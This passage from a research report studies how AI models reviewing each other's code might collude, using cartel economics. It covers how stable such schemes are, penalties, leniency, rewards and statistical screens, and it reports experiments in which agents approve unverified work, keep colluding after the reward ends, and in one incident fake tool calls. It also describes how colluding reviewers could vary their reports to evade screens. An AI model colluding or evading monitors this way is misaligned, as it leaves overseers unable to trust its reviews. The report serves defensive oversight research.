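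But a total alone doesn't help anyone fix code, so someone else would have to make the repairs. Pooling also fails with two participants, because each can subtract its own share from the total to find the other's. It doesn't always stop larger groups either, since two of the cartels Harrington studied chose to share only totals.

Delay lets a defector profit for longer before its partner responds. If the partner learns of each report only in time to respond $D$ rounds later, the defector can gain $d-c$ in each of those $D$ rounds. After that it loses $c-n$ a round. If partners eventually see every report, the scheme holds only if

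$$(d-c)(1-\delta^{D}) \;\le\; \delta^{D}(c-n)$$

With the payoffs of the earlier example ($d=10$, $c=6$, $n=2$), this reduces to $\delta^D \ge 0.5$. At $\delta = 0.9$, the scheme fails once the delay reaches seven rounds. Spacing out the rounds gave the same figure, but only for participants that discount by elapsed time, whereas a delay also works on those that discount by the number of rounds. It doesn't work on a perfectly patient model, because $\delta^D$ is then 1 for any delay.

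The delay also harms the work of honest models, since a model that gets no feedback on a mistake for seven rounds may repeat it in all seven. The overseer could report urgent faults to a separate repair team immediately and delay only the feedback to the model that wrote the code, though that model may detect that someone has changed its code.

### Changing partners and tasks

Changing partners at random makes it less likely that a defector will soon meet the model it reported. Suppose an overseer has $N$ models and pairs them afresh each round. If a model punishes only the partner that reported it, the two meet with chance $1/(N-1)$ in any later round. The stability condition becomes

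$$d-c \;\le\; \frac{1}{N-1}\cdot\frac{q\,\delta\,(c-n)}{1-\delta}$$

In the example with $\delta = 0.9$, a scheme among models that detect every defection fails once there are more than ten models. If they detect only a quarter of defections, it fails with as few as four models.

Changing the models' partners works only if the overseer hides their past verdicts from new partners. If every model can look up who has reported whom, any of them can punish a defector.

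Models could also punish defection without knowing who defected. Suppose any model whose faults a partner reports starts to check everyone honestly. Its next partner then does the same, so honest checking spreads. In a pool of 12, it would reach nearly every model about four rounds after the first report. That is fast enough to deter defection in the example, so random pairing alone would not break such a scheme. But a single ordinary complaint mistaken for a defection would set off the same collapse. If each of the 12 models has a 1% chance per round of making that mistake, the scheme lasts only about nine rounds on average.

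These figures come from the theoretical model, not from an experiment, and they assume that the threat of punishment sustains the scheme. Copies of one AI model that cooperate because they are alike will have the same reason to cooperate with every new partner.

Reassigning tasks is meant to disrupt division, where each model stays out of the others' areas. It breaks a division based on precedent, unless the new holder of an area also keeps quiet about the faults it finds there (see the comparison of schemes). However, a reviewer that knows some code well probably finds more of its faults, so moving reviewers to unfamiliar code may mean they miss more. To limit this, an overseer can reassign a random tenth of the files each round instead of swapping whole areas. Each reviewer then keeps most of its familiar files from one round to the next, and any given file has a 65% chance of changing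 hands within ten rounds. The choice should be random because models that know when a swap is coming could clean up beforehand.

### Mutual approval after the reward ends

Cahyono tested several remedies on pairs of agents that had already begun to approve each other's work. The pairs played Shi, Zhang and Yang's game, in which the rule requires a complete log, but the log never fits through the channel and the reward is higher for accepting anyway. Cahyono saved each pair's history after the second episode in which both agents accepted, then resumed it under different conditions, so every comparison started from the same pairs. Three models supplied 15 pairs each.

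The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next three to five episodes.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, but accepting without the log costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
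| Same penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops without notice; past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops without notice; reasons for verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice; private notes deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward stops without notice; all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward started the behaviour, but most pairs continued without it. One DeepSeek agent wrote that the reward was no longer given, then accepted as before. The agents seem to have acted out of habit rather than in exchange for the reward, which helps explain why a penalty given without explanation had little effect.

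Deleting all memory ended mutual approval in every pair, but deleting part of it usually did not. GPT-6-Luna depended on the record of past chat and, to a lesser extent, on the reasons given for verdicts. DeepSeek kept up mutual approval whichever single part was deleted. Deleting the chat cut mutual approval from 100% to 22% among the Gemini pairs that had begun without an explicit agreement. The five Gemini pairs that had begun with one still approved each other 96% of the time, perhaps because they had restated the agreement elsewhere in memory. Deleting everything is safer because an overseer can't easily tell in advance which part of a model's memory matters.

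Limiting agents to a short memory might be enough to keep coordination from outlasting its reward. In a smaller test with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, agents that remembered only their last two episodes stopped approving each other as soon as the reward stopped. Agents that remembered five approved each other a few more times, then stopped for good. Agents with their full history were still approving each other in 72% of episodes ten episodes after the reward stopped. The agents apparently continued because they remembered being rewarded, and remembering later, unrewarded approvals did not keep them going.

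Clearing memory helps only briefly if the reward remains. When Cahyono wiped both agents' memories but kept the reward, all 15 DeepSeek pairs, four Gemini pairs and two GPT-6-Luna pairs had again approved each other twice within five episodes. The overseer would have to clear memory repeatedly, each time before the habit forms. In the original pairs, it took an average of about three episodes to form with DeepSeek, six with GPT-6-Luna and seven with Gemini, excluding pairs that took more than ten. Clearing memory every three episodes would therefore interrupt many of the GPT-6-Luna and Gemini pairs but fewer of the DeepSeek ones. It would also erase what honest reviewers had learned about the code, and the agents could still pick up the old pattern from shared files left in place.

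### Replacing a partner or removing the cause

Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a new one. With the reward stopped, the new agent never accepted unverified work, so mutual approval ended. The agent that stayed still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts when it was GPT-6-Luna, 99% when it was DeepSeek and 56% when it was Gemini. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agents they had a new partner made no difference.

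With the reward still running, mutual approval came back. The table shows how many runs reached two new mutual approvals within five episodes.

| Model | One experienced agent kept | Both agents fresh |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Experienced agents clearly made newcomers more likely to accept only with Gemini, whose newcomers accepted in 49% of verdicts beside an experienced agent, compared with 22% in fresh pairs. The difference was small for GPT-6-Luna, and there was none for DeepSeek. Most newcomers learned from the reward to accept. Mutual approval returned sooner because one agent was already accepting, so only the newcomer had to start.

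An overseer who replaces only the agent caught breaking a rule may therefore have to do it again soon. Replacement failed in another way in a pilot with five price-setting markets. In three of them, the two GPT-6-Luna sellers had settled on high prices. Replacing one seller with a fresh copy ended that pattern but did not restore competition, as the new copy opened with a price even higher than a monopolist would charge.

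Giving the agents the complete logs worked best. Agents that had been approving each other immediately began to read the logs and rejected planted faults almost every time, as described in the comparison of schemes. This worked without erasing their memories or catching them first. The logs made honest checking possible, and it now served the agents better than blind acceptance. The result is weaker evidence about models that want faulty work to get through, because giving them the logs would not remove that motive.

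Closing the channel completely, so that no messages or logs got through, also sharply reduced acceptance among GPT-6-Luna agents that had been approving each other. They accepted in only 4 of 60 verdicts, compared with 50 of 60 when they had short messages, even though the reward still favoured accepting. The earlier expectation that mutual approval would probably still form without messages therefore looks too pessimistic for this model, although the test lasted only three episodes. The agents seem to have needed the short summaries to justify accepting. Reviewers that reject nearly everything are not checking usefully, so an overseer who closes the channel between them has to deliver the evidence some other way.

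These rates may overstate how persistent mutual approval is, since Cahyono studied only pairs that took it up within ten episodes. Persistence also depended on the task. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped cut mutual approval to 1 of 25 episodes.

### Mixing different models

Mixing different models is meant to remove the similarity that lets copies settle on the same choice. In the wiki experiment by Tan and co-authors, mixed swarms colluded somewhat less than unmixed swarms did on average. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers in other ways and found that some differences mattered much more than others.

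| Sellers | Final price compared with the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers, same model | +22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | +10% |
| One that cannot see the other's past prices | +7% |
| A 32-billion-parameter and a 14-billion-parameter model | +21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | +2% to +8% |
| Five patient sellers, same model | +3% |

The figure for five sellers uses the benchmark for two, so, as explained earlier, it makes them look more competitive than they were.

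Model size made almost no difference to the final price. The larger model became the natural leader, holding its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented until it learned to follow. This took 458 rounds on average, compared with 195 for two copies of the larger model. The delay from mismatched sizes might still protect an overseer whose models work together only briefly.

Unequal patience had a larger effect. Keppo and colleagues created it by telling one seller to care only about the current round, and an overseer could give a reviewer the same instruction. With GPT-5 mini, this lowered prices from 57% above the competitive level to 36% above it. Telling two patient GPT-5 mini sellers to avoid collusion worked far better, lowering prices from the same starting point to 29% below the competitive level. But an overseer can't count on an untrusted model to follow either instruction.

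A Q-learning program doesn't respond to attempts to coordinate, but it can't review code. Automated tests may serve a similar purpose, because they report the same faults whatever the other reviewers do. However, they miss many faults that a language model would find.

In Cahyono's game, using a different model for the newcomer did not prevent mutual approval while the reward was in place. Mutual approval returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were fresh. Which model the newcomer used mattered more than whether it differed from the experienced agent's. Compared with a newcomer of the experienced agent's own model, a GPT-6-Luna newcomer lowered mutual approval beside an experienced DeepSeek agent, while a DeepSeek newcomer raised it beside an experienced GPT-6-Luna agent.

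Mixing models from different developers can make review worse if only one available model is good at the job. An overseer who adds a weaker reviewer for variety may miss more faults through that reviewer's mistakes than through any scheme. The overseer should measure which known faults each candidate finds before assuming that a second developer's model adds protection.

### Can diversity prevent collusion?

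In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that designers can readily prevent collusion, even among systems far more capable than people. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates the argument. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, meet repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is also easier if the scheme can survive one member's refusal. Drexler proposes reversing these conditions by using many systems with different histories and opposing objectives, restricting their communication, and giving them one-off decisions with no memory of earlier ones. Designers can also arrange the work so that one honest critic is enough to expose a deception.

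In the stability condition, one-off decisions without memory remove the threat of later punishment, and limited observation lowers $q$. Drexler thinks these measures take little extra effort because good engineering already calls for much of this, such as having several systems propose answers while others look for mistakes, sending each system only the information it needs, and using a fixed model that treats every problem afresh. But his argument is about systems that answer questions, and it applies less well to agents that work on the same code for weeks and need to remember it.

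Critics doubt that the available models are diverse enough. Language models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they may share blind spots, habits and knowledge of their situation. Goel et al. and Gorbett et al. both measured shared errors that support this doubt.

This matters for the single honest critic. Suppose ten critics each stay silent about a given fault 80% of the time. If they decide independently, all ten stay silent only 11% of the time. Now suppose every critic has learned to ignore the same half of all faults, and each independently ignores 60% of the rest. Each still stays silent 80% of the time, but all ten are now silent about half the time. Adding more critics of the same kind would barely change this.

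Another objection is that very capable systems may not accept the game their designer has set up. If they would all do better by cooperating, they have reason to look for a way to do it that the designer didn't foresee. Copies of the same model may be able to cooperate without communicating, since each can expect the others to reason as it does. A designer can respond by treating any number of copies as one source of information and giving the critic's role to something else. Restricting communication would also stop copies from coordinating on anything that depends on facts only one of them knows. But even with these measures, sufficiently different systems may still find a common interest.

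Drexler claims that some arrangement of diverse systems can prevent collusion, but many ordinary arrangements could still fail. The experiments so far support the parts of his argument about objectives and information more than the idea that different models are enough. Unequal patience and unequal data lowered prices substantially, while a difference in size did not. A newcomer from another developer soon learned to approve unchecked work when the reward favoured it. An overseer who pairs models from two developers, but gives both the same instructions and reward and lets both read the same log, has met very few of Drexler's conditions.

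## Paying for honest checks and reports

An overseer can also change what each model gains by reporting a fault or keeping quiet about it. In the stability condition, a penalty for passing bad work lowers $c$, the payoff from keeping to the scheme, and a reward for a correct report raises $d$, the payoff from defecting. Competition authorities use both when they fine cartels and offer leniency to members who confess. Some of these incentives have strengthened cartels in laboratory experiments, and none can influence a model that doesn't care about the payoff.

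### Random checks

Suppose a reviewer gains $g$ by approving code without reading it, but loses $L$ instead if the overseer catches it. If the overseer catches a share $a$ of these approvals, each one earns the reviewer $(1-a)g - aL$ on average. That is negative, so the reviewer does better to read the code, when

$$a > \frac{g}{g+L}$$

For a gain of 2 and a penalty of 18, the overseer has to catch more than 10% of unread approvals. A penalty of 38 lowers the figure to 5%, so a harsher penalty can make up for rarer checks.

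Approvals given without reading the code are hard to catch, because rechecking sound code doesn't reveal whether the reviewer read it. If 13% of the code is faulty, the overseer must recheck 77% of approvals to catch 10% of the unread ones. If only 5% is faulty, a penalty of 18 is too small even if the overseer rechecks everything. Planting known faults and recording which files the reviewer opened both help. Honest reviewers who miss a fault are also penalized, so reading the code is less of an advantage than the formula implies.

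Random checks also weaken a scheme between two reviewers. In the earlier example, each reviewer earns 6 points a round while both pass faults, 10 by defecting and 2 once the scheme has broken down. Suppose the overseer rechecks a share $a$ of all code, rejects the faults it finds and takes 20 points from the reviewer that passed them. Each participant then earns an average of $6(1-a) - 20a$ a round from the scheme, while a defector avoids the penalty. With $\delta = 0.9$ and partners that notice every defection, the scheme fails once the overseer rechecks about 13% of the code. An overseer who could end the scheme but not penalise anyone had to catch it in 44% of rounds. Even perfectly patient participants would abandon the scheme at about 15%, because they would then earn more by checking honestly.

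Penalties are probably better at deterring a scheme than at ending one, since an unexplained penalty in Cahyono's experiment did little to stop mutual approval once it had become a habit.

### A race to report

Leniency gives participants a reason to reveal a scheme. Idowu and colleagues report that the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by telling the European Commission about its cartel, while the Commission fined the other members 2.93 billion euros in 2016.

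Suppose an authority fines each firm in a two-firm cartel 200 and has a 10% chance per period of discovering the cartel without a report. A firm that reports alone pays nothing, and if both report at once, each pays 100. A firm that is sure its partner will stay silent saves only 20 on average by reporting. It saves 60 if there is a 50% chance that the partner will report, and 100 if the partner is certain to report. Reporting also ends the profits from collusion, so a firm may well stay silent if it trusts its partner, but distrust gives it a reason to report first.

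*Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) analyses how an authority with a limited budget should use leniency. In the model, confessions prove the case and shorten investigations, which frees the authority to open new ones. But lower fines also make collusion cheaper, and firms may plan to collude, confess whenever an investigation opens and then resume colluding. Motta and Polo find that the gain from shorter investigations outweighs the harm from lower fines if the authority's budget is too small to deter collusion altogether.

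They also find that leniency must remain available after an investigation begins. If the authority investigates 10% of industries and proves half its cases, a cartel member faces a 5% chance of a fine beforehand and a 50% chance once an investigation opens. A confession is likely to be worth a reduced fine only after that point. In their main model, however, every firm that cooperates gets the reduction, so firms aren't racing to confess first. The model also assumes that the authority never convicts an innocent firm.

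Other models are less favourable to leniency. In *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion*, Emons (2020) finds that leniency has no effect on sufficiently patient firms and may even increase collusion. *The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation* finds that full leniency always makes collusion harder but partial leniency can make it easier.

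Field evidence is indirect because nobody can count undetected cartels. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should rise soon after its introduction. If it also deters cartels, discoveries should later fall because there are fewer to find. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, applied a model of cartel behaviour to 20 years of American cartel charges and found results consistent with both effects. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, point out that a study by Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced leniency in 1996. Zhou and Gartner, in *Delays in Leniency Application*, found that European firms often apply for leniency long after their cartel has collapsed, when a report can help convict the members but is too late to end the scheme.

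### When reports become a threat

Bigoni and colleagues tested fines, leniency and rewards on pairs of students in Stockholm and Rome who set prices from 0 to 12. The competitive price was 3, and a price of 9 gave the highest joint profit. Two students formed a cartel if both agreed to discuss prices. The fine and the chance of discovery were the same as in the example above. Students could report a cartel secretly, before they saw their partner's price, or publicly afterwards. With fines alone, a student who reported still paid the full fine. In the sessions with rewards, if only one student reported, that student received the partner's fine.

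| | No enforcement | Fines | Leniency | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a cartel, average per period | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Cartels reported, per period | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Average price within cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |

Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but raised the average price, because students used reports as a punishment. When a partner undercut the agreed price, 29% of the victims reported the cartel, although this cost them 200 as well. In Rome, Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report, and the average price within cartels fell from 5.0 to 3.6 because the threat of a report no longer supported it.

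Theorists had warned that leniency could make this worse by letting a victim punish a defector at no cost. In the experiment, students who undercut their partner under leniency usually reported the cartel at the same moment, so the partner had nothing left to report. The cartels that survived still kept their prices high. After a successful period of collusion, students who broke the agreement went on to earn 119 points a period under leniency and 160 under fines alone. Fear of a longer price war may therefore have kept the others in line. (The figure of 7.0 somewhat overstates the effect, since under leniency most price wars took place after a report had dissolved the cartel.)

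Rewards worked best. Students reported 118 of 120 cartels in the first period, and many seem to have formed a cartel only to report their partner and collect the reward. A pair could have taken turns reporting so that the rewards cancelled out the fines, but none did. Bigoni and colleagues note that an authority can prevent this by keeping the reward below the fines the other members pay.

These cartels all began with a conversation, which was itself the offence. Prices outside cartels were higher under fines (4.2) than without enforcement (3.5), and Bigoni and colleagues suggest that tacit collusion may have replaced some explicit collusion. An overseer who rewards reports of secret agreements could have the same problem. Rewarding reports of faults avoids it, because the faults exist whether or not anyone agreed to hide them.

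*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (2014), a later experiment by the same researchers, found that leniency deterred cartels mainly through fear that a partner would report. High fines had a strong effect even when the authority had no chance of discovering a cartel itself. This is encouraging for an overseer who is bad at detecting schemes, but copies of one model that expect each other to choose alike may have little fear of being reported.

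### Keeping a reviewer's pay secret

A partner may also try to bribe a reviewer to stay silent. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2018) shows that an overseer can sometimes prevent such deals by randomly varying the reviewer's pay and telling only the reviewer the amount.

In the model, an agent decides whether to commit an offence. A monitor sees the offence and either reports it or takes a bribe to hide it. If the overseer detects a false report, the monitor loses its wage. Suppose the offence is worth 5 to the agent, a report would cost the agent 10, and the overseer detects half of all false reports. A monitor paid 10 would lose 5 on average by hiding the offence, so it refuses any bribe below 5, and the agent gains nothing by offending. If the wage is only 8, the agent can offer a bribe of slightly more than 4 and still gain nearly 1.

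Now suppose the overseer pays half the monitors 10 and the other half nothing, and agents can't tell which monitor they face. A tiny bribe works on the unpaid monitors, but the paid ones report the agent, which costs the agent 5 on average. A bribe large enough to work on every monitor also costs 5. Either way, the agent gains nothing from the offence, and the average wage has fallen from 10 to 5. The best possible spread of wages would lower it to about 3. Ortner and Chassang estimate the saving at more than half under plausible assumptions.

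Random pay can also make deterrence more expensive if monitors already differ, in ways that agents can't see, in how reluctant they are to take a bribe. Whether it does depends on the distribution of that reluctance, which an overseer is unlikely to know for AI models. Ortner and Chassang suggest comparing monitors who receive different pay under the same random scheme, and moving slightly towards the pay that goes with more reports. Comparing total reports before and after a policy change is unreliable, because reports can fall while offences rise.

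Models that can't communicate can't negotiate a bribe, but they can return favours. Secret rewards make that harder too. In the running example, a reviewer earns 4 for a report and loses 36 in future payoffs if its partner notices. Suppose the overseer instead offers 80 in one randomly chosen round out of twenty and nothing in the others, which leaves the average at 4. The reviewer then does better to report in that round. If both models could see the reward, they could excuse the report and carry on with the scheme, but when only the reviewer sees it, its partner can't tell an excusable report from any other defection.

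The overseer should tell the reviewer its reward and hide it only from the partner, because hiding it from the reviewer too can protect a scheme. Ortner and Chassang assume that monitors can't prove what they earn, which may not be true of models that can read each other's prompts or logs. A reviewer that knows it will earn nothing in nineteen rounds has no reason to check carefully in those rounds, so the overseer should probably pay something in every round.

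### What a penalty means to a model

A fine deters a firm because the firm wants money and will still exist when it has to pay. Neither is necessarily true of an AI model. Idowu and colleagues list three kinds of sanction for AI agents: lower rewards, loss of abilities such as shared memory or certain tools, and exclusion from the system. They also describe simulations by Chica and others in which learning programs set prices on competing platforms. Collusion fell to almost nothing as the penalty for charging more than the market average grew.

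Those programs learned directly from the penalty, so it was bound to affect them. A language model in use often doesn't learn from its score, so the score can influence its choices only if the model has a goal that depends on it. The developer can still change the model's later behaviour by using the score in training. Taking away a tool or withdrawing the model at least limits what the model can do, whatever its goals.

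Sanctions also need an identity that persists, which is why Idowu and colleagues worry about slightly altered copies. An overseer who controls the deployment can carry a model's record over to later versions, but a model that cares only about the current session would have no reason to fear what happens to those versions.

Some leniency schemes for AI try to protect the first participant to defect. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee for pricing programs, in which the authority guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price but pays only if the others retaliate. The guarantee removes the punishment, so the right side of the stability condition falls to zero and each seller has a reason to cut first. In theory the authority never has to pay. Protecting reviewers this way would be harder. The usual retaliation against a reviewer is to start checking its code honestly,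 so compensating it would mean paying it for the faults in its own code.

Hiding the report is more practical. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2014) that if an authority responds too reliably to reports, its response reveals who reported, and offenders can silence monitors by threatening to retaliate. Suppose reviewers report a tenth of all code, and the overseer inspects every reported piece and a random fifth of the rest. Only 36% of the inspected pieces were reported, so an author whose code is inspected can't conclude that its reviewer defected.

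### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

The right reward depends on what the overseer can verify. Luo and colleagues studied this in Shi, Zhang and Yang's game, which forbids accepting a partner's work without its complete log. If only correct verdicts earn points, accepting blindly earns more on average than rejecting whenever the work's chance $p$ of being correct is above one half.

An obvious remedy is an extra penalty for accepting faulty work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and wrongly accepting loses a further $\lambda$. Blind acceptance still pays more when

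$$p - (1-p)(1+\lambda) > (1-p) - p, \qquad \text{that is, } \lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

In the game, $p$ was about 0.87, so the penalty would have to exceed about 11. It would have to exceed 36 if the work were correct 95% of the time, and 196 at 99%. Agents that are better at their tasks therefore need a larger penalty as reviewers. The overseer would also have to keep adjusting the penalty, and large penalties for rare events make training erratic.

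PROVE, the training method that Luo and colleagues propose, rewards a verdict according to the evidence behind it:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
| Complete log received, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better however reliable the partner is. But a correct verdict based on the log earns more than rejecting without it, so agents also have a reason to obtain the log.

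Luo and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each. The agents still saw the game's original feedback, which usually marked their rejections as wrong. Luo and colleagues also rewarded other steps by their effects. For example, they scored a private note by the agent's next verdict, and work on the agent's own task by whether the answer was correct. After four of the twelve rounds of training, agents trained with the reward for their own task solved 87% of their tasks and approved each other in 8% of episodes, compared with 81% and 25% for agents trained without it.

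Luo and colleagues then tested the fully trained model on ten new sequences of ten episodes in which the log could not fit:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | 65% | 1% |
| Verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Tasks solved correctly | 87% | 87% |

The improvement lasted beyond the six episodes used in training and carried over to a reworded rule and to shorter and longer messages. It also held when Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner did so in 69%. Both accepted in 8.5% of episodes, so training one reviewer of a pair removed most of the mutual approval.

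Training made agents less susceptible to the misleading feedback. After being told that a rejection was wrong, untrained agents wrote a note loosening the rule 78% of the time, and 72% of those notes led to an acceptance in the next episode. Trained agents wrote such a note 32% of the time, and 9% of those notes led to an acceptance.

The trained agents became better at following the rule than at finding faults. They rejected 70% of faulty work overall, up from 25%, but largely because they rejected almost everything when the log could not fit. In games where the log could fit, the published figures imply that they rejected 13 of 28 faulty pieces, compared with 8 of 26 before training. The reward also requires the overseer to know which work is correct whenever the log arrives. The game supplied that information, but in practice an overseer might have it for only a sample of the work.

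PROVE removed a habit that the game's feedback had taught. A model could still wait for the log, as the rule requires, and then deliberately misjudge it to let faulty work through. Luo and colleagues tested only pairs of agents in one game, with a rule that a program could check. The method doesn't cover rules where judging the evidence takes expertise.

### Limiting false reports

An overseer who rewards every report will get false ones. Idowu and colleagues expect that agents might file false reports strategically against competitors. They add that human whistleblowers can hand over emails and documents, while an AI model's account of a scheme may be hard to verify. A model that has learned to approve everything might not recognise that it is part of a scheme, so it would have nothing to report.

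Penalties for false reports help, but they also discourage honest reviewers who are unsure. If a confirmed report earns a reward of $b$ and a refuted one brings a penalty of $f$, a reviewer gains on average from reporting only if its confidence exceeds $f/(b+f)$. With a reward of 4 and a penalty of 12, it needs to be more than 75% sure, so a reviewer that is 60% sure it has found a serious fault would keep quiet.

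The overseer can use a smaller penalty when the evidence is easy to check. For example, a reviewer could submit a test that the code fails, and the overseer could run it before paying. The evidence has to come from a source that the models can't alter. METR found that agents in the July 2026 incident had faked tool calls in their own transcripts. Luo and colleagues suggest using cryptographically signed tool outputs or logs that nobody can edit.

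Verification doesn't stop two reviewers from deliberately putting real faults in their own work for each other to find. In the running example, an author loses 6 when its partner reports a fault and the partner gains 4, so the pair loses 2 each time. If the reward were 7, the pair would gain 1 each time. The overseer should therefore keep the reward below what the author loses, much as an authority should keep rewards below the other members' fines. The occasional reward of 80 meets this condition on average, but only if the author can't tell when it applies.

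### The same rule, different models

Even a well-designed rule may affect models differently. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, had language models set prices in a two-seller market and tried three forms of oversight: recording the prices, requiring one revision, and vetoing prices. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price. Requiring a revision worked best on DeepSeek-Chat V3 and pushed its price below the competitive level. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above that level under all three.

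Anto and Vazquez trace the differences to how each model interpreted the rule in its notes. DeepSeek-Chat V3 treated the price cap as a target to exceed, while Claude Sonnet 4 treated the lower price as a discovery about the market. GPT-5.4 mini treated the cap as a limit and priced just below it. A reviewer that treated limits the same way might make as many unread approvals as its limit allowed. An overseer should therefore test a rule on each model it will apply to, and repeat the test after replacing a model.

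## Detecting coordination from outcomes, records and reasoning

When models coordinate without messages, an overseer has no communication to intercept, but can still examine their verdicts, their written reasoning and, with access to the models themselves, their internal activity. Competition authorities often have only firms' conduct as evidence of collusion, and several of their statistical methods also apply to models that review each other.

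### What cartel screens measure

A screen is a statistical test that singles out firms or markets for closer investigation. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a study of railway procurement, treats screening as the first step of a process that may end in a conviction. Structural screens single out markets where a cartel would be easy to run, and the German railways use them. Behavioural screens look for traces of a cartel in what firms do. Three of those traces have counterparts among reviewers:

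| Trace of a cartel | Counterpart among reviewers | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prices or bids that vary unusually little | A number of fault reports that hardly changes from batch to batch | A quota in the instructions |
| Winning bids that follow a pattern | Reviewers that pass each other's faults, or take turns doing so | A shared speciality or a work schedule |
| Bids that make no sense for a competitor | Approval of code after the reviewer has recorded a fault in it | The reviewer judged the fault harmless |

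*Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) measures how much bids vary by dividing their standard deviation by their average, which gives the coefficient of variation. It suggests that collusion could be occurring if the median of this figure falls by half. A program that combined several such measures correctly classified at least nine in ten groups of bidders, on average, in Italy, Japan and Switzerland. Such programs learn from cartels that authorities have already exposed, and an overseer of AI models has no comparable collection of confirmed schemes.

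An overseer can still calculate how much honest reports should vary. Suppose a reviewer sees code in batches of 100 pieces and reports an average of 10 per batch. If faults turn up independently, that count should have a standard deviation of 3. A reviewer whose count stays between 9 and 11 for ten batches in a row is suspiciously steady, since chance would produce such a run about once in 15,000 tries.

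The overseer can look for patterns between models by tabulating how often each reviewer passes each author's faulty work. *A network approach to cartel detection in public auction markets* (2019) found that collusion seems more likely in groups of firms that deal often with one another and rarely with outsiders. Two models that are lenient only with each other would stand out in the same way. According to the study, such patterns can't prove collusion, but they show where to collect more detailed data.

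Passing a screen is only weak evidence that firms are not colluding. Bajari and Ye proposed testing whether pairs of firms bid independently, as competitors should. According to *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020), Imhof found that these tests cleared too many of the colluding pairs in a known cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino.

### Screens that honest reviewers pass

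Low variation and odd patterns can have innocent causes, so Chassang and Ortner favour "safe tests", which a competitive firm is almost certain to pass, given enough data, whatever its market conditions. They count a firm as competitive if each of its choices maximises its current profit, given what the other firms do. A firm fails only if its behaviour would not be competitive under any plausible assumptions about its costs and information.

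If a builder always wins contracts by bidding at least 3% below the next-lowest bid, it could have asked for 2% more each time and still won. A builder that was competing honestly might misjudge one contract like this, but over hundreds of contracts it should notice and raise its price. A cartel might leave the gap on purpose, to make sure its chosen bidder wins.

The test requires care when a current choice affects future costs. Chassang and Ortner give the example of a competitive firm that sells below cost to gain experience. Similarly, an honest reviewer with limited time might let a small fault pass to leave time for worse ones.

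An overseer can test reviewers by putting names on the code at random. An honest reviewer should be as likely to report a fault under its partner's name as under a stranger's, regardless of its skill or the code's difficulty, so the test should rarely flag one wrongly. Suppose a reviewer reports 12 of 20 known faults under a stranger's name but only 4 of 20 under its partner's. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 1% of the time. The test would still miss some schemes. For example, a reviewer that ignores everyone's faults equally would show no gap.

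Participants may also adapt to a screen. Models that know what the overseer measures could vary their reports on purpose, as the zinc phosphate producers did with their irregular rotation. Chassang and Ortner describe a worse possibility, in which a cartel uses the threat of a regulatory crackdown to stop its members from breaking the agreement. An overseer could create that threat by accident. If a sudden rise in fault reports led to an investigation and penalties for both models, a reviewer that began to check honestly would trigger its own penalty.

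A safe test avoids this problem because a participant can always pass by behaving honestly. Chassang and Ortner cite a result that such tests do not harm competitive industries or create new ways to collude, even when cartels adapt to them.

### How far to trust a flag

Even an accurate screen flags mostly honest pairs if few pairs collude. Suppose 2% of model pairs collude, and a screen catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of honest pairs. Among 1,000 pairs, the results would be:

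| | Pairs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Honest | 980 | 49 | 931 |
| Total | 1,000 | 65 | 935 |

Only 16 of the 65 flagged pairs are colluding, but a flag still raises the probability of collusion from 2% to about 25% ($0.016/0.065 \approx 0.25$).

A flagged pair is three times as likely to be honest as colluding, so the flag alone meets none of the American standards of proof. Chassang and Ortner translate these standards into rough odds of guilt: better than even for an ordinary civil case, two to one for "clear and convincing evidence" and ten to one for a criminal conviction. If flagged pairs then take a second test with the same accuracy, about 13 colluding pairs and 2 or 3 honest ones fail both, which raises the odds of guilt to about five to one.

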